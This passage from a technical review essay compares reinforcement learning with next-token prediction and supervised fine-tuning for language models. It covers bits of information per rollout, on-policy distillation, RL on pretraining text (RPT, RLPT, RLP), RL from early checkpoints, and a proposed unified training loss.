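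Much of the information in pretraining concerns wording, as Ord acknowledges with the example of a hastily written comment on a discussion board. Ord supports the figure of 3 bits per token by dividing an estimate of GPT-4's size, about 30 trillion bits of parameters, by its roughly 10 trillion training tokens. But a network can't use all those bits for storage. Schulman cites experiments in which networks stored about 2 bits per parameter, and at that rate GPT-4 could have kept only about 0.2 bits per token.

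A rollout can also carry more than one bit if the score is graded. Ord doubted that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from partial credit, but even a few can make a large difference. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) compared a binary (0/1) reward with one that counts how many of the required conditions a program provably meets, with the rest of the setup unchanged. The graded reward reached 93.5% on writing code, compared with 71.0% for the binary reward, and 76.7% on repairing annotations, compared with 75.2%. The graded reward can still rank the rollouts when all of them fail, whereas the binary reward gives the whole group zero advantage.

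Ord explains RL's success by arguing that the shortage of information limits breadth rather than depth. DeepMind's Atari systems became superhuman at single games, but training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. Pretraining, by contrast, covers thousands of subjects that nobody chose individually. In *The sample efficiency black hole*, Patel (2026) similarly argues that recent progress seems to have come more from wider and better data than from learning more per example.

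### A few bits about the right goal

In a July 2026 reply to the bit-counting argument, Beren Millidge accepts the counts but finds them hard to reconcile with results. RL can produce strong gains in as few as ten updates, while ten updates of pretraining achieve almost nothing. Within hundreds or thousands of updates, RL can take a model from barely managing a task to almost perfect performance. Millidge argues that RL's faster gains must come from the objective rather than the data, because SFT on a model's own successful rollouts does worse than RL even though the SFT loss covers every token.

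On this account, next-token prediction supplies a lot of information, but most of it has little to do with succeeding at any particular task, and the gradients from this irrelevant information act as noise. A reward supplies very little information, but all of it is about success. Millidge compares RL to lowering the learning rate late in pretraining, which makes updates less noisy and quickly reduces the loss. But lowering the learning rate improves the model slightly at everything text prediction involves, while RL concentrates the improvement on one kind of task.

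Millidge also expects a few bits of feedback to be enough only when the pretrained model is already close to the goal, since they can't teach a language from scratch. Mid-training helps because it raises the pass rate and leaves RL less to learn. Older RL systems had to learn everything from rewards, which would explain why they needed so much practice to play simple games.

There is evidence that a few bits can be enough. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) froze Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and trained only 13 numbers, totaling 208 bits, that adjust its weights through fixed random matrices. GRPO raised accuracy on GSM8K from 76% to 91%, while SFT with the same 13 numbers reached 83%. With 120 numbers, GRPO reached 95% and SFT 84%. Much like Millidge, they argue that over many rollouts, features that matter for the reward correlate with it and the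 rest cancel out, whereas SFT has to store both kinds.

Some of the gain may come from formatting, since the untrained model scores 88.2% on GSM8K in another evaluation in the paper. But on six mathematics benchmarks, training 13 numbers raised the average from 40.3 to 50.1, about two-thirds of the gain from training the whole network. The comparison with SFT is less informative, because the SFT model learned from answers it hadn't written.

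The speed of RL is weaker evidence than it looks. Ten updates in the Olmo 3 run used about 150 million tokens of rollouts. RL also starts from a pretrained model, so it should be compared with SFT on the same model, and SFT can be fast too. In *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Sagtani and Garg (2026) trained a model to diagnose failed training runs. Fifteen steps of GRPO raised its score from 0.311 to 0.314, while SFT on 1,200 demonstrations reached 0.785 on the hard problems.

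Early gains can also come from learning the expected format, which *Tina* (2025) proposes as the main reason small add-on networks learn so quickly from RL. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, tested a reward for any complete, explicit answer, right or wrong. The reward raised the accuracy of sampled answers from 42.5% to 60.3%. But when the model always chose its most likely token, accuracy fell from 67.3% to 63.7%, so the model hadn't become better at the problems.

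Millidge's explanation also needs a correction, because the update from a single RL rollout is no cleaner than an SFT update. A reward of 1 makes every token in the rollout more likely, including the irrelevant ones. The irrelevant parts of the update cancel only on average, and they cancel equally well in next-token prediction on fresh correct rollouts, where the expected update on any one prompt has the same direction as in RL.

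RL can, however, estimate that direction with less noise. Suppose every rollout contains an irrelevant choice between "so" and "thus". The variance that this choice adds is proportional to the average squared weight on a rollout:

$$\mathbb{E}[r^2]=p\quad\text{without a baseline},\qquad \mathbb{E}[(r-p)^2]=p(1-p)\quad\text{with baseline }p.$$

At a pass rate of 0.9, using the failures reduces the noise from 0.9 to 0.09 without changing the expected update. At a pass rate of 0.1, it reduces the noise only from 0.1 to 0.09. A version of the signal-to-noise account still holds, but the improvement comes from comparing successes with failures, and it is large only on prompts that the model usually solves.

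Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025) shows that the noise alone can harm a model. The lab sampled answers from Qwen3-32B and trained the same model on all of them with ordinary SFT. The expected update is zero at first, yet the model got worse at following instructions at every practical learning rate. The lab attributes this to finite batches, each of which differs slightly from the model's true distribution and so changes the model. The earlier samples are then off-policy, and training on them continues the drift.

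### Training on the model's own successes

Millidge's conclusion depends on the premise that SFT on a model's own successes does worse than RL. Whether this is true depends mostly on how often the model writes new answers.

Chaudhry tested the premise on a synthetic counting task with Qwen3-4B-Base. For SFT, the base model wrote 192 answers to each prompt, and the model trained on the correct ones with the best of nine settings. GRPO used the same prompts and checker with a single untuned recipe. Xiong, Yao and colleagues, in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025), instead had the current model write new answers in every round, using a pool of about 860,000 mathematics problems. These are the accuracies, in per cent:

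| | Before training | Own successes, sampled once | Own successes, resampled | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chaudhry, 73 selected prompts | 67.3 | 66.9 | 70.1 (three rounds) | 77.8 |
| Chaudhry, 100 mixed prompts | 67.3 | 69.6 | not tested | 78.8 |
| Xiong and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 23.6 | not tested | 52.3 | 56.3 |
| Xiong and colleagues, LLaMA-3.2-3B | 13.1 | not tested | 25.9 | 28.4 |

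On the 100 mixed prompts, both of Chaudhry's methods used 19,200 rollouts, so GRPO's 9.2-point lead didn't come from having more rollouts. On the 73 selected prompts, three rounds of resampling recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points, or about 30%. That gain is uncertain because running the same evaluation on a different machine could change a score by up to 2.3 points.

In the experiments by Xiong and colleagues, GRPO led training on successes by only 4.0 and 2.5 points. Adding clipping and importance weighting, which corrects for rollouts from slightly older parameters, to training on successes reduced GRPO's lead to 0.2 and 0.8 points. Training on successes improved the model faster for the first 100 to 200 rounds. The model's answers then became less varied, and GRPO overtook this method.

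*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* gives one reason refreshing rollouts matters so much here. Training only on successes pushes a model to stay close to the model that generated them, which limits its progress until it generates new successes. Chaudhry's GRPO run refreshed its rollouts 300 times.

The mix of prompts probably mattered too. In Chaudhry's mixed set, a third of the prompts were hard, but they supplied only 595 of the 7,961 correct answers used for SFT. In GRPO, a prompt stops contributing to training once all its rollouts succeed, so training increasingly concentrates on the harder prompts, and most of GRPO's improvement was on hard problems. Limiting the number of answers per prompt might have narrowed the gap without changing the objective, but Chaudhry did not test this.

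Incorrect solutions also carry information. If a correct and an incorrect solution are identical up to one step, comparing them singles out that step, which the correct solution alone doesn't do. *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* (2024) formalizes this argument. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) found that during one phase of training, each extra wrong example raised accuracy up to ten times as much as an extra correct one, and that plausible near-misses helped most.

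*Aletheia* (2026) compared the value of failures and fresh rollouts by training models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters to judge code. At every size, a method that included failures but was only partly on-policy beat a fully on-policy method that used only successes. The advantage of fresh successes over fixed ones shrank from 13.6% to 8.6% as the models grew.

A model can learn from its failures without a conventional RL algorithm. *RIFT* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) weighted all of a model's own answers by reward in a modified SFT loss, which consistently beat SFT on the successes alone. *NFT* (2025) used a supervised method to train on both successes and failures, and performed about as well as GRPO. But *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that training on failures alone is effective mainly when the model is already strong in the subject.

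Millidge's premise therefore holds for a set of successes that is fixed or rarely refreshed, but only weakly for one that the model renews every round. The premise also doesn't show that the objective is responsible, because GRPO differs from SFT on successes in other ways: it also trains on failures, and its mix of prompts and the age of its generated text are different. All of these are differences in data if data includes the weights on completions.

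### A teacher that scores every token

SFT on another model's answers differs from RL both in who writes the text and in how dense the feedback is. On-policy distillation separates the two. The student writes a rollout, and a teacher model then scores each token by how likely it would have been to write that token in the same place:

| | Who writes | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on a teacher's answers | teacher | every token |
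| RL | student | one score per rollout |
| On-policy distillation | student | every token |

The reward for each token is $\ln(q/s)$, where $q$ is the probability that the teacher gives the token and $s$ is the probability that the student gives it. Averaged over the student's text, this reward is the negative of the reverse KL divergence from student to teacher. Suppose the student writes "8 × 7 = 54", giving "54" a probability of 0.3, while the teacher gives it 0.01. The reward for that token is $\ln(0.01/0.3)$, or −3.4. If the student then correctly adds 280 and 54 to get 334, the teacher also gives "334" a high probability, so the reward for that token is close to zero even though the final answer is wrong. RL would have given every token in the rollout the same negative advantage.

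Thinking Machines Lab tested the effect of denser feedback directly. It trained Qwen3-8B-Base with RL on mathematics, then used the resulting model as the teacher to distill into a fresh copy of the base model. The copy reached the teacher's level in fewer than ten updates, compared with 70 for RL. The lab estimates that distillation used 50 to 100 times less compute, partly because it also used shorter rollouts and smaller batches. The model being trained wrote its own text in both runs, so the comparison isolates the effect of the feedback fairly well. A student trained on a single prompt also nearly matched the teacher, using 5,120 rollouts.

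These savings leave out the computing needed to train the teacher. Distillation only had to copy a good strategy, while RL had to discover one, and the lab describes RL as using most of its computing on search. The lab also quotes the Qwen team's figures from a comparison with a separate, larger teacher. Starting from a model that scored 55.0% on AIME 2024, RL reached 67.6% in 17,920 GPU-hours, and on-policy distillation reached 74.4% in about 1,800.

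The lab also compared on-policy distillation with SFT on another model's answers. SFT on 400,000 prompts brought Qwen3-8B-Base to 60% on AIME 2024. Another 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised this to 70%. Extrapolating from the earlier trend, the lab estimates that SFT would have needed about 2 million prompts to reach the same score, and 9 to 30 times as much computing.

Later work found that dense feedback isn't always useful. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter student with two teachers of similar ability. Training with the first, which was the same model after RL, closed more than 80% of the gap between student and teacher. Training with the second, a slightly stronger 7-billion-parameter model from the student's family without the extra RL, brought no improvement. Yet the second teacher's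 average reward per token distinguished correct from incorrect rollouts as well as the first's did. Li and colleagues suggest that the second teacher's token-level rewards pulled in conflicting directions and partly cancelled, but they did not test this.

The reverse experiment used the RL-trained model as the student. When the teacher was the student's own earlier version, the student lost all its gains from RL. Its score fell to about the same level with the 7-billion-parameter teacher, even though that teacher scored slightly higher than the RL-trained model. The token-level reward measures agreement with the teacher, so it can supply thousands of scores per rollout and still make the student's answers less accurate.

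Denser feedback also became less reliable as rollouts grew longer. Limits of 3,000 to 7,000 tokens worked best. Runs with limits of 10,000 or 15,000 became unstable late in training, and the instability started at the end of the rollouts. When the teacher took over one of the student's long solutions after 1,000 tokens, it was 37 percentage points more accurate than the student, but after 16,000 tokens it was only 2 points more accurate. A reward based only on the token the student had written at each position worked about as well as comparing 64 candidate tokens.

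*SFT, RL, and On-Policy Distillation Through a Distributional Lens* describes a related trade-off in self-distillation, where a model with extra information teaches itself. Some of the largest token-level differences between teacher and student may reflect only style, while a verifiable reward is sparse but less biased. This fits Millidge's point that the relevance of feedback matters as well as its amount. But the lab's experiment with an RL-trained teacher shows that, when the goal stays the same, more feedback per rollout makes learning much faster.

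### Why old rollouts cause trouble

RL on language models is also unusually sensitive to rollouts that don't come from the current model. Millidge notes that tiny numerical differences between the software that generates text and the software that trains the model can make a run collapse, even if they don't visibly affect the text. Systems that learned Atari games, by contrast, could reuse large stores of past gameplay.

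Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, is common in SFT. But in RL, it makes the model that learns from a rollout differ at random from the model that generated it. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) therefore sets dropout to zero and calls its use in RL a "correctness bug".

The reason is that a policy-gradient update needs more than a text and a score. To correct for a change in the model, the trainer has to know the probability that the generating model gave each token, and weights the token by the ratio

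$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

Small errors in this ratio compound if the trainer multiplies it across all the tokens in a rollout. With independent random errors of about 1% per token, the product for 10,000 tokens would typically be off by a factor of 2.7. Next-token prediction doesn't use the ratio, so it doesn't matter who wrote the corpus or how likely they were to write it.

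Millidge explains the sensitivity in terms of bias and variance. When a system learns from scratch, the few bits of reward it receives are so noisy that reusing old data is worth the bias it introduces. A pretrained model is already so finely tuned that almost any bias makes it worse. But SFT and mid-training use large amounts of text from other writers and often improve the model, so off-policy text can't be harmful in itself.

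Reusing failures is a more specific cause, because it can produce the runaway negative updates described earlier. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* points out that training without failures is stable. This fits the earlier finding that SFT worked well on correct answers up to an epoch old.

Training on successes alone does not completely remove the need to limit how far each batch can move the model. When Xiong and colleagues added the probability ratio to their success-only method to correct for the age of the rollouts, but did not clip it, the method did worse than with no correction. Adding clipping, which limits how far each batch can move the model, raised accuracy on the Qwen model from 52.3% to 56.1%.

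## Reinforcement learning on pretraining text and on early checkpoints

Most of the experiments so far kept the loss close to next-token prediction and changed who wrote the text. In 2025 several groups instead kept the text and changed the objective. They ran RL on ordinary documents, using each document's continuation as the answer key. The model reads part of a document, writes some reasoning, and gets a reward that depends on the text that actually follows. In the template from the first section, the corpus supplies the prompts and determines the weights, while the model writes the completions.

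Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) proposed Reinforcement Pre-Training (RPT) in June. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) proposed RLPT in September, in *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data*. *RLP* uses a different kind of reward from either.

| | What the model writes | Reward | Tokens updated | Starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPT | reasoning, then a guess at the next token | 1 if the guess matches the text, otherwise 0 | reasoning and guess | a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model |
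| RLPT | reasoning, then a sentence | 1 if a judge model finds that the meaning matches, otherwise 0 | reasoning and sentence | base models after SFT on instructions |
| RLP | reasoning only | the rise in the log-probability of the actual next token | reasoning | pretrained models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters |

Despite the names, all three start from a model that next-token prediction has already trained.

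### Rewarding a correct guess

RPT cuts a passage off at some token and has the model reason about what comes next, then guess, eight times. Each attempt, or rollout, earns a reward of 1 if the guess exactly matches the start of the real continuation and stops at the end of a token. After "The quick brown fox", both "jumps" and "jumps over" would earn 1. GRPO then updates the model on every token of each rollout, including the reasoning.

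This is an expensive way to read. With responses of up to 8,192 tokens, the model may write 65,000 tokens to learn from one token of the corpus. Dong and colleagues therefore skipped the easy positions, which they identified by running a small model over the text and measuring its uncertainty. Their corpus contained 4,428 competition mathematics problems with solutions, and the main run made 1,000 updates on 256 positions each. The starting model was R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which had already learned to write long reasoning. These are its next-token accuracies on held-out text, in per cent:

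| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RPT, predicting directly | 41.60 | 29.46 | 20.43 |
| Before RPT, reasoning first | 3.31 | 1.66 | 1.41 |
| After RPT, reasoning first | 45.11 | 33.56 | 23.75 |

Most of the rise from 3% to 45% must come from learning an unfamiliar task, since the same model could already predict 42% of these tokens without reasoning. The gain of 3 to 4 points over direct prediction is more meaningful, but even that comparison favours RPT, because the direct predictor was not trained on this corpus.

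Dong and colleagues did include next-token prediction on the same corpus in another test. They gave each model a short run of RL on 256 problems with checkable answers and measured accuracy on 200 others. Accuracy rose from 51.2% to 52.7% for the original model, from 56.3% to 58.3% for the RPT model, and from 10.7% to only 13.0% for the model with extra next-token prediction. Before RL, the extra next-token prediction had lowered accuracy from 51% to 11%, which is too large a fall to be explained by lost mathematical knowledge. The corpus contains brief solutions without long reasoning, so training on it alone probably taught the model to stop reasoning at length. The test is therefore a poor measure of what a model can learn from the text through next-token prediction.

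The 0/1 reward also changes the goal. As in the earlier fox example, it trains the model for accuracy and sacrifices calibration. A related weakness, noted in *From $P(y|x)$ to $P(y)$*, is that ordinary text usually has several valid continuations. A guess that RPT marks wrong may therefore be a good next word. Dong and colleagues tried some softer rewards, including one that gave a wrong guess credit equal to its probability under the model, and found similar performance.

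### Judging whole sentences

RLPT trains a model to predict sentences and scores them by meaning instead of exact wording. In one task, the model predicts the next sentence from the start of a document. In the other, it predicts a missing sentence from the text on both sides. A separate language model compares the prediction with the real text and gives a reward of 1 if the meanings match and 0 if they don't.

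Siheng Li and colleagues first required the prediction to mean exactly the same as the target sentence, which worked poorly. Sentences range from a single formula to a whole argument, so the model often wrote more than the target sentence covered and received no reward. Li and colleagues then accepted any prediction whose meaning matched the beginning of the real continuation. Responses grew longer under this rule, and mathematics scores improved.

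The text came from Wikipedia, scientific papers and discussion threads, with curated question-and-answer data added for mathematics. On Qwen3-4B-Base, RLPT raised MMLU-Pro from 59.7 to 64.8 and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 31.3 to 39.4. It also raised accuracy from 20.6% to 27.2% on AIME 2024 and from 21.9% to 27.2% on AIME 2025. RL on problems with checkable answers, without RLPT, reached 27.6% and 27.7% on the same two exams. Doing RLPT first raised these scores to 29.9% and 29.0%.

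We can't tell from these figures whether the objective was responsible, because Siheng Li and colleagues compare the model after RLPT with the same model before it, not with a model trained by next-token prediction on the same documents. The judge also adds knowledge from outside the corpus, because it determines which differences in wording matter.

### Rewarding a useful thought

RLP never asks the model to guess. At a position $t$ in a document, the model writes a thought $c$ after the context $x_{<t}$. The same network then computes the probability of the actual next token $x_t$ with the thought in view. The reward is

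$$r(c)=\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t},c)-\log \bar p(x_t\mid x_{<t}),$$

where $\bar p$ is a slowly updated average of the model's recent versions, which predicts the token without a thought.

Suppose the document reads "280 + 56 =" and continues with "336", and $\bar p$ gives that token a probability of 0.2. A thought that works through the addition raises the probability to 0.8 and gets a reward of $\ln 4$, or 1.39. A confused thought lowers it to 0.1 and gets a reward of −0.69. If the model wrote only these two thoughts, subtracting their average reward and applying RLP's correction for small groups would give advantages of 2.08 and −2.08. RLP updates only the tokens of the thoughts, treats the reward as a constant, and includes no ordinary next-token loss.

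Since the reward is a logarithm, its average over the text equals the amount by which the thought reduces cross-entropy. RLP therefore keeps the goal of next-token prediction but trains the model to write a thought before predicting. Because it averages log-probabilities across thoughts, RLP favours thoughts that help reliably. If two equally likely thoughts give the right token probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1, the model's overall probability for that token is 0.45, but the average log-probability corresponds to only 0.28.

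The paper compares RLP with further next-token prediction on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, using a mixed corpus of mathematics and general reasoning. It estimates that the computing RLP used on 170 million tokens of text would cover 6 billion tokens of ordinary training. These are the averages over mathematics and science benchmarks:

| | Text | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | none | 34.19 |
| Next-token prediction, same text | 170 million tokens | 35.01 |
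| Next-token prediction, same compute | 6 billion tokens | 38.04 |
| RLP | 170 million tokens | 43.36 |

Extra compute alone doesn't explain RLP's lead of 5.3 points, but the next-token baseline may have been weak. The next-token runs used a peak learning rate of 0.000001, which is common in RL but very low for pretraining. They also used batches of 6 million tokens, so 170 million tokens allowed only about 28 updates, while RLP made 200.

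The added reasoning tokens explain much more. When the experimenters limited completions to 512 tokens, the average was 24.65, well below the untrained model's 34.03 on the same measure. It rose to 38.89 with 1,024 tokens and 42.17 with 2,048. The choice of text hardly mattered. Six corpora, from competition problems to crawled web pages, all gave averages between 41.4 and 43.4. RLP therefore looks more like practice at reasoning before answering than a way to extract knowledge from documents, since the corpora would probably differ more in their results if it mainly extracted knowledge.

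Ordinary post-training gives a model the same practice. After identical SFT and RL, the 1.7-billion-parameter RLP model's lead over the model trained with continued next-token prediction shrank from 5.2 points to 2.6. RLP raised a 12-billion-parameter model's average from 42.81 to 61.32, but after post-training the model averaged 65.31 without RLP and 68.09 with it. On science questions averaged over several samples, the post-trained version without RLP scored higher, 66.86 to 64.83.

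RLP also outscored RPT from the same starting model, 43.35 to 41.69 on equal text and 42.86 to 35.68 at equal compute. Both methods learn from the model's own reasoning about the same documents, so this is fairly good evidence that the form of the reward matters.

### A stronger next-token baseline

Tang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Next-Chunk Reasoning RL Really Better than SFT?*, point out that earlier studies compared RL on text with next-token prediction on only that text. They include PretrainZero, a December 2025 method that starts from a base model and applies RL to spans of text, in this criticism. Training on text without long reasoning disrupts a model's habit of reasoning, as apparently happened to RPT's baseline. A simple remedy is to mix examples of long reasoning into the training text.

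They tested this on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base with two sets of mathematics data from one problem-solving forum. One had 421,000 short solutions. The other had 152,000 long solutions that DeepSeek-V3.2 had written, all with correct final answers. Every model then had the same final stage of RL on problems with checkable answers. These are averages over six competition benchmarks:

| Training before the final RL | Before the final RL | After |
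|---|---|---|
| SFT on long solutions only | 48.9 | 59.0 |
| SFT on short solutions, then on long | 48.5 | 51.7 |
| SFT on both, mixed | 24.6 | 67.4 |
| SFT on long solutions, then RPT on short | 50.8 | 64.2 |
| SFT on long solutions, then RLPT on short | 51.2 | 63.6 |

RL on the short solutions added about 5 points to what the long solutions achieved alone, but mixing the two sets in ordinary SFT added more than 8. On the short solutions, the RL methods used over 60 times as many GPU-hours as SFT. The order of the text mattered more than the choice of objective. The two runs that used only SFT on both sets had the same loss and documents but finished nearly 16 points apart. Training on the long solutions last seems to have overwritten part of what the model learned from the short ones. On 100 problems from the short set, the model trained in sequence scored 59.2% after the final RL, while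 the model trained on the mixed sets scored 68.6%.

The mixed model had the lowest score before RL but the highest at the end. Its low early score came largely from inconsistent formatting, which the final stage corrected.

To see what the model had learned from RL on text, Tang and colleagues sampled 2,048 positions that RPT's filter had marked as hard. Direct prediction was right on about 48% of them throughout training, so many needed no reasoning. Accuracy with reasoning rose from 29% to 55%, but the reasoning became short and repetitive, and mostly continued the last few words. Keeping the outputs varied did not improve the final result. Since RL covers much less of a corpus than SFT with the same compute, Tang and colleagues also ran RPT and RLPT starting from the mixed model, which had already been trained on the whole corpus. Scores after the final RL stayed the same or fell slightly.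 On AIME 2024, for example, they fell from 87.5 to 86.4 with RPT and 87.2 with RLPT.

These results cover only mathematics and a single mixing ratio, and Tang and colleagues did not test RLP's log-probability reward. For RPT and RLPT, though, the results suggest that the earlier gains came mostly from training the model on the text without damaging its reasoning format.

Two 2026 papers by other researchers develop the approach further. *LoopRPT* adapts RPT to looped models, which pass their internal state through the same layers repeatedly instead of writing out all their reasoning. It reports that easy tokens dominate the feedback, much as Tang and colleagues found, and concentrates its updates on hard ones. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* tests a new pretraining method on safety as well. It argues that removing unsafe text from a corpus leaves a model unable to deal with unsafe requests.

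### How early reinforcement learning can start

Starting RL earlier in pretraining can also show what RL requires from next-token prediction. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch on 50 billion tokens, a fifth of them high-quality mathematics. They then applied several kinds of further training to each checkpoint saved along the way. RL used GRPO with a reward for a correct final answer and a small reward for correct format. SFT used written solutions to the same problems.

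After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, RL raised accuracy on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%. This is very early, since estimates from scaling research put the recommended amount for a model of this size at about 20 billion tokens. The 2% was measured with eight worked examples in the prompt, so RL probably did more than teach the model the answer format.

The 18% is a favourable figure, however, because the results show the best run for each early checkpoint. The first version of the work, *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (February 2026), reports that each of these checkpoints had four runs. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some runs did not improve at all, depending only on the random seed. Two runs from the 4-billion-token checkpoint had almost identical reward curves on their training problems, but only one learned to solve new problems. The other earned only the reward for format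 on held-out problems, and its pass@32 on GSM8K fell. These failures stopped at about 10 billion tokens.

From then on, when SFT used one solution per problem, RL beat it on single attempts and matched SFT followed by RL. The dataset has about 23 solutions per problem. When Bansal and colleagues used all of them, SFT had higher pass@8 and pass@32 than RL, and SFT followed by RL was best on single attempts. The comparison between objectives therefore depended on how many solutions SFT received, as Hou and colleagues' result depended on whether they matched the amount of text.

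RL did less well on MATH, which has harder, competition-style problems. It raised scores by 5 to 10 points at each checkpoint but never matched SFT. To close the gap, Bansal and colleagues tried a larger model, with 4 billion parameters and the same pretraining text. It scored higher throughout but gained no more from RL than the smaller model had. They also tried adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics to the small model's pretraining. This made the gain from RL much larger, and RL then matched SFT. Some of the added text was solutions to MATH-style problems, so the model had already received some of the training that SFT provides.

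More rollouts per problem didn't substitute for better pretraining. On both easy and hard problem sets, RL with 5 rollouts reached about the same final accuracy as RL with 64, and used less compute for most of the run.

### Sharpening and expansion

In 2025, Yue and colleagues questioned whether RL gives a model any ability that its base model lacked. RL often raises pass@1 while leaving pass@$k$ unchanged or lower for large $k$. Researchers call this sharpening, meaning that the model becomes more reliable on problems it could already solve in a few attempts. In expansion, pass@$k$ also rises for large $k$, so the model solves a wider range of problems.

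Bansal and colleagues found that, from the same checkpoints, RL's effect on pass@32 depended on whether SFT came first. When it did, SFT raised pass@32 considerably, and RL then raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. When RL started directly from the checkpoint, both measures rose. Their explanation is that SFT had already trained the model on solutions to the training problems, leaving few new ones to find during RL.

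Expansion in this sense need not involve new kinds of reasoning. If every problem had a pass rate of 2%, pass@32 would be $1-0.98^{32}$, or 48%. At a pass rate of 18%, pass@32 would be 99.8%, even if RL had only made existing solutions more common. A weak model has much more room for this kind of improvement than a model after SFT. Whether RL appears to sharpen or expand therefore depends partly on the starting model and the choice of $k$. Testing for new reasoning would require far more than 32 samples from the base model.

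Bansal and colleagues also found that SFT lowered scores on six benchmarks outside mathematics by 4 to 8 points on average, while RL left them almost unchanged. This agrees with the earlier studies of forgetting, but SFT again used a higher learning rate than RL, this time 40 times higher.

### Learning from rare worked solutions

*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* uses a small problem to explain why RL can quickly produce an ability that extensive pretraining has not. The model sees $d$ numbers, each 1 or −1, and must give their product, known as the parity. A fraction $q$ of the training examples are long and show the running product one step at a time, while the rest are short and contain only the answer.

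Each step of a long example multiplies only two numbers, so the model learns long examples quickly. A short example requires multiplying all $d$ numbers at once, which is extremely hard for neural networks to learn when $d$ is large. Next-token prediction also trains the model to produce long and short answers in the same proportions as its training text. It writes a long, correct answer with probability $q$ and otherwise guesses, so with $q=0.25$ it is right $0.25+0.75/2$, or 62.5%, of the time.

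Always choosing the likeliest token, known as greedy decoding, makes this model worse. A long answer starts by repeating the first number, and a short guess happens to equal that number half the time. Once the model has written it, the probability that a long answer continues is

$$\frac{q}{q+(1-q)/2}=\frac{2q}{1+q},$$

which is 0.4 for $q=0.25$. The likeliest choice is then to stop, and the answer is no better than a coin toss. Long answers win only if $q$ is above 1/3.

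The model then generates answers and trains only on the correct ones. All the long answers are correct but only half the short ones are, so the share of long answers also becomes $2q/(1+q)$. Each round doubles the odds of a long answer. Starting from $q=0.25$, one round raises the share to 0.4, which is enough for greedy decoding to always be right. Starting from $q=0.01$, it takes six rounds. The paper proves this for a simplified model made of linear predictors. The total number of training steps grows only polynomially with $d$, provided that long examples aren't exponentially rare.

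Transformers behaved the same way. When the input had 50 numbers and a quarter of the training examples were long, greedy accuracy was still at chance after more than 10 million training sequences, but rose to 100% soon after RL began. If RL started too early, the answers could get longer without becoming correct. In a harder test, multiplying seven-digit numbers with only 10% long examples, the model never learned the long method during pretraining, so RL could not reinforce it. Results were similar with real text. Llama 3.2 3B was trained on school mathematics data in which only 5% of the solutions included reasoning, and its accuracy levelled off below that of a model trained on data that always included it. RL closed the gap within relatively few samples.

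The theorem gives a clear case in which RL achieves what next-token prediction alone would need an enormous number of examples to achieve. It also supports the claim that the two differ mainly in their training data. Ordinary next-token prediction would succeed at once on a corpus with 40% long examples, and one round of RL produces exactly that mixture. A quarter of the pretrained model's samples already show the ability, but greedy decoding hides it. RL uses a checker to identify which part of the corpus should get more weight.

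### Why reinforcement learning needs a model that sometimes succeeds

None of these methods would get far starting from random parameters. An untrained model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives each token about the same probability, so it would write a correct answer of three particular tokens about once in 33 trillion attempts. Without any successful attempts, GRPO gets no signal, and giving hard prompts more weight doesn't help.

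Pretraining text offers an easier target, since RPT's reward needs only one matching token. But even if the untrained model guessed directly, without having to reason or follow a format, only about one in 4,000 groups of eight guesses would contain a correct token. With cross-entropy, the model would learn from all 4,000 positions without generating anything. RLP's reward scores every thought, whether or not it leads to a correct prediction. But an untrained network would make nearly the same prediction whatever the thought contained, so the scores would hardly differ. RLP also doesn't train the prediction itself.

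The amount of pretraining needed before RL depends on the task. Bansal and colleagues found that a checkpoint's pass@$k$ before RL was a good predictor of its pass@$k$ afterwards. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, found a similar relationship in chess. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then trained them with SFT on reasoning and RL on puzzles. The pretraining loss predicted how well a model would play after a given amount of RL, and models that had seen more games improved faster during RL.

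The difference between the two objectives is therefore greatest at the start of training, when only next-token prediction gives the model much to learn from. Once the model sometimes succeeds, the text it has learned from largely determines what RL can add. In the experiments with MATH, training on 10 billion tokens of suitable text increased the gain from RL, but using a model with four times as many parameters did not.

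## One training procedure for every stage

If the text a model has already learned from largely determines what RL can add, developers have to decide when to introduce that text as well as what it should contain. They usually settle the timing by running the stages in a fixed order. In October 2026, Song and colleagues proposed replacing the stages with a single procedure called unified training, which minimises the same loss throughout and changes only the mixture of text. Their proposal is the most direct statement of the claim that pretraining and RL differ in their data.

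### One loss, several sources

For any source of text $q$, the loss is the ordinary cross-entropy. Unified training adds up the losses from several sources:

$$\mathcal L_t(\theta)=\sum_i\lambda_i(t)\,\mathcal L(\theta;q_i),\qquad \mathcal L(\theta;q)=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

Here $\lambda_i(t)$ is the amount of source $i$ in the mixture at step $t$. A corpus is a fixed source. RL belongs in the sum because, as shown earlier, its update fits the model to its own correct answers. Its source is therefore the success-conditioned distribution of whichever model generated the rollouts.

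In practice, each token has a weight. The trainer multiplies the token's negative log-probability by that weight, adds up the results and divides by the number of tokens. For a prompt with several rollouts, let $\hat p$ be the share that are correct:

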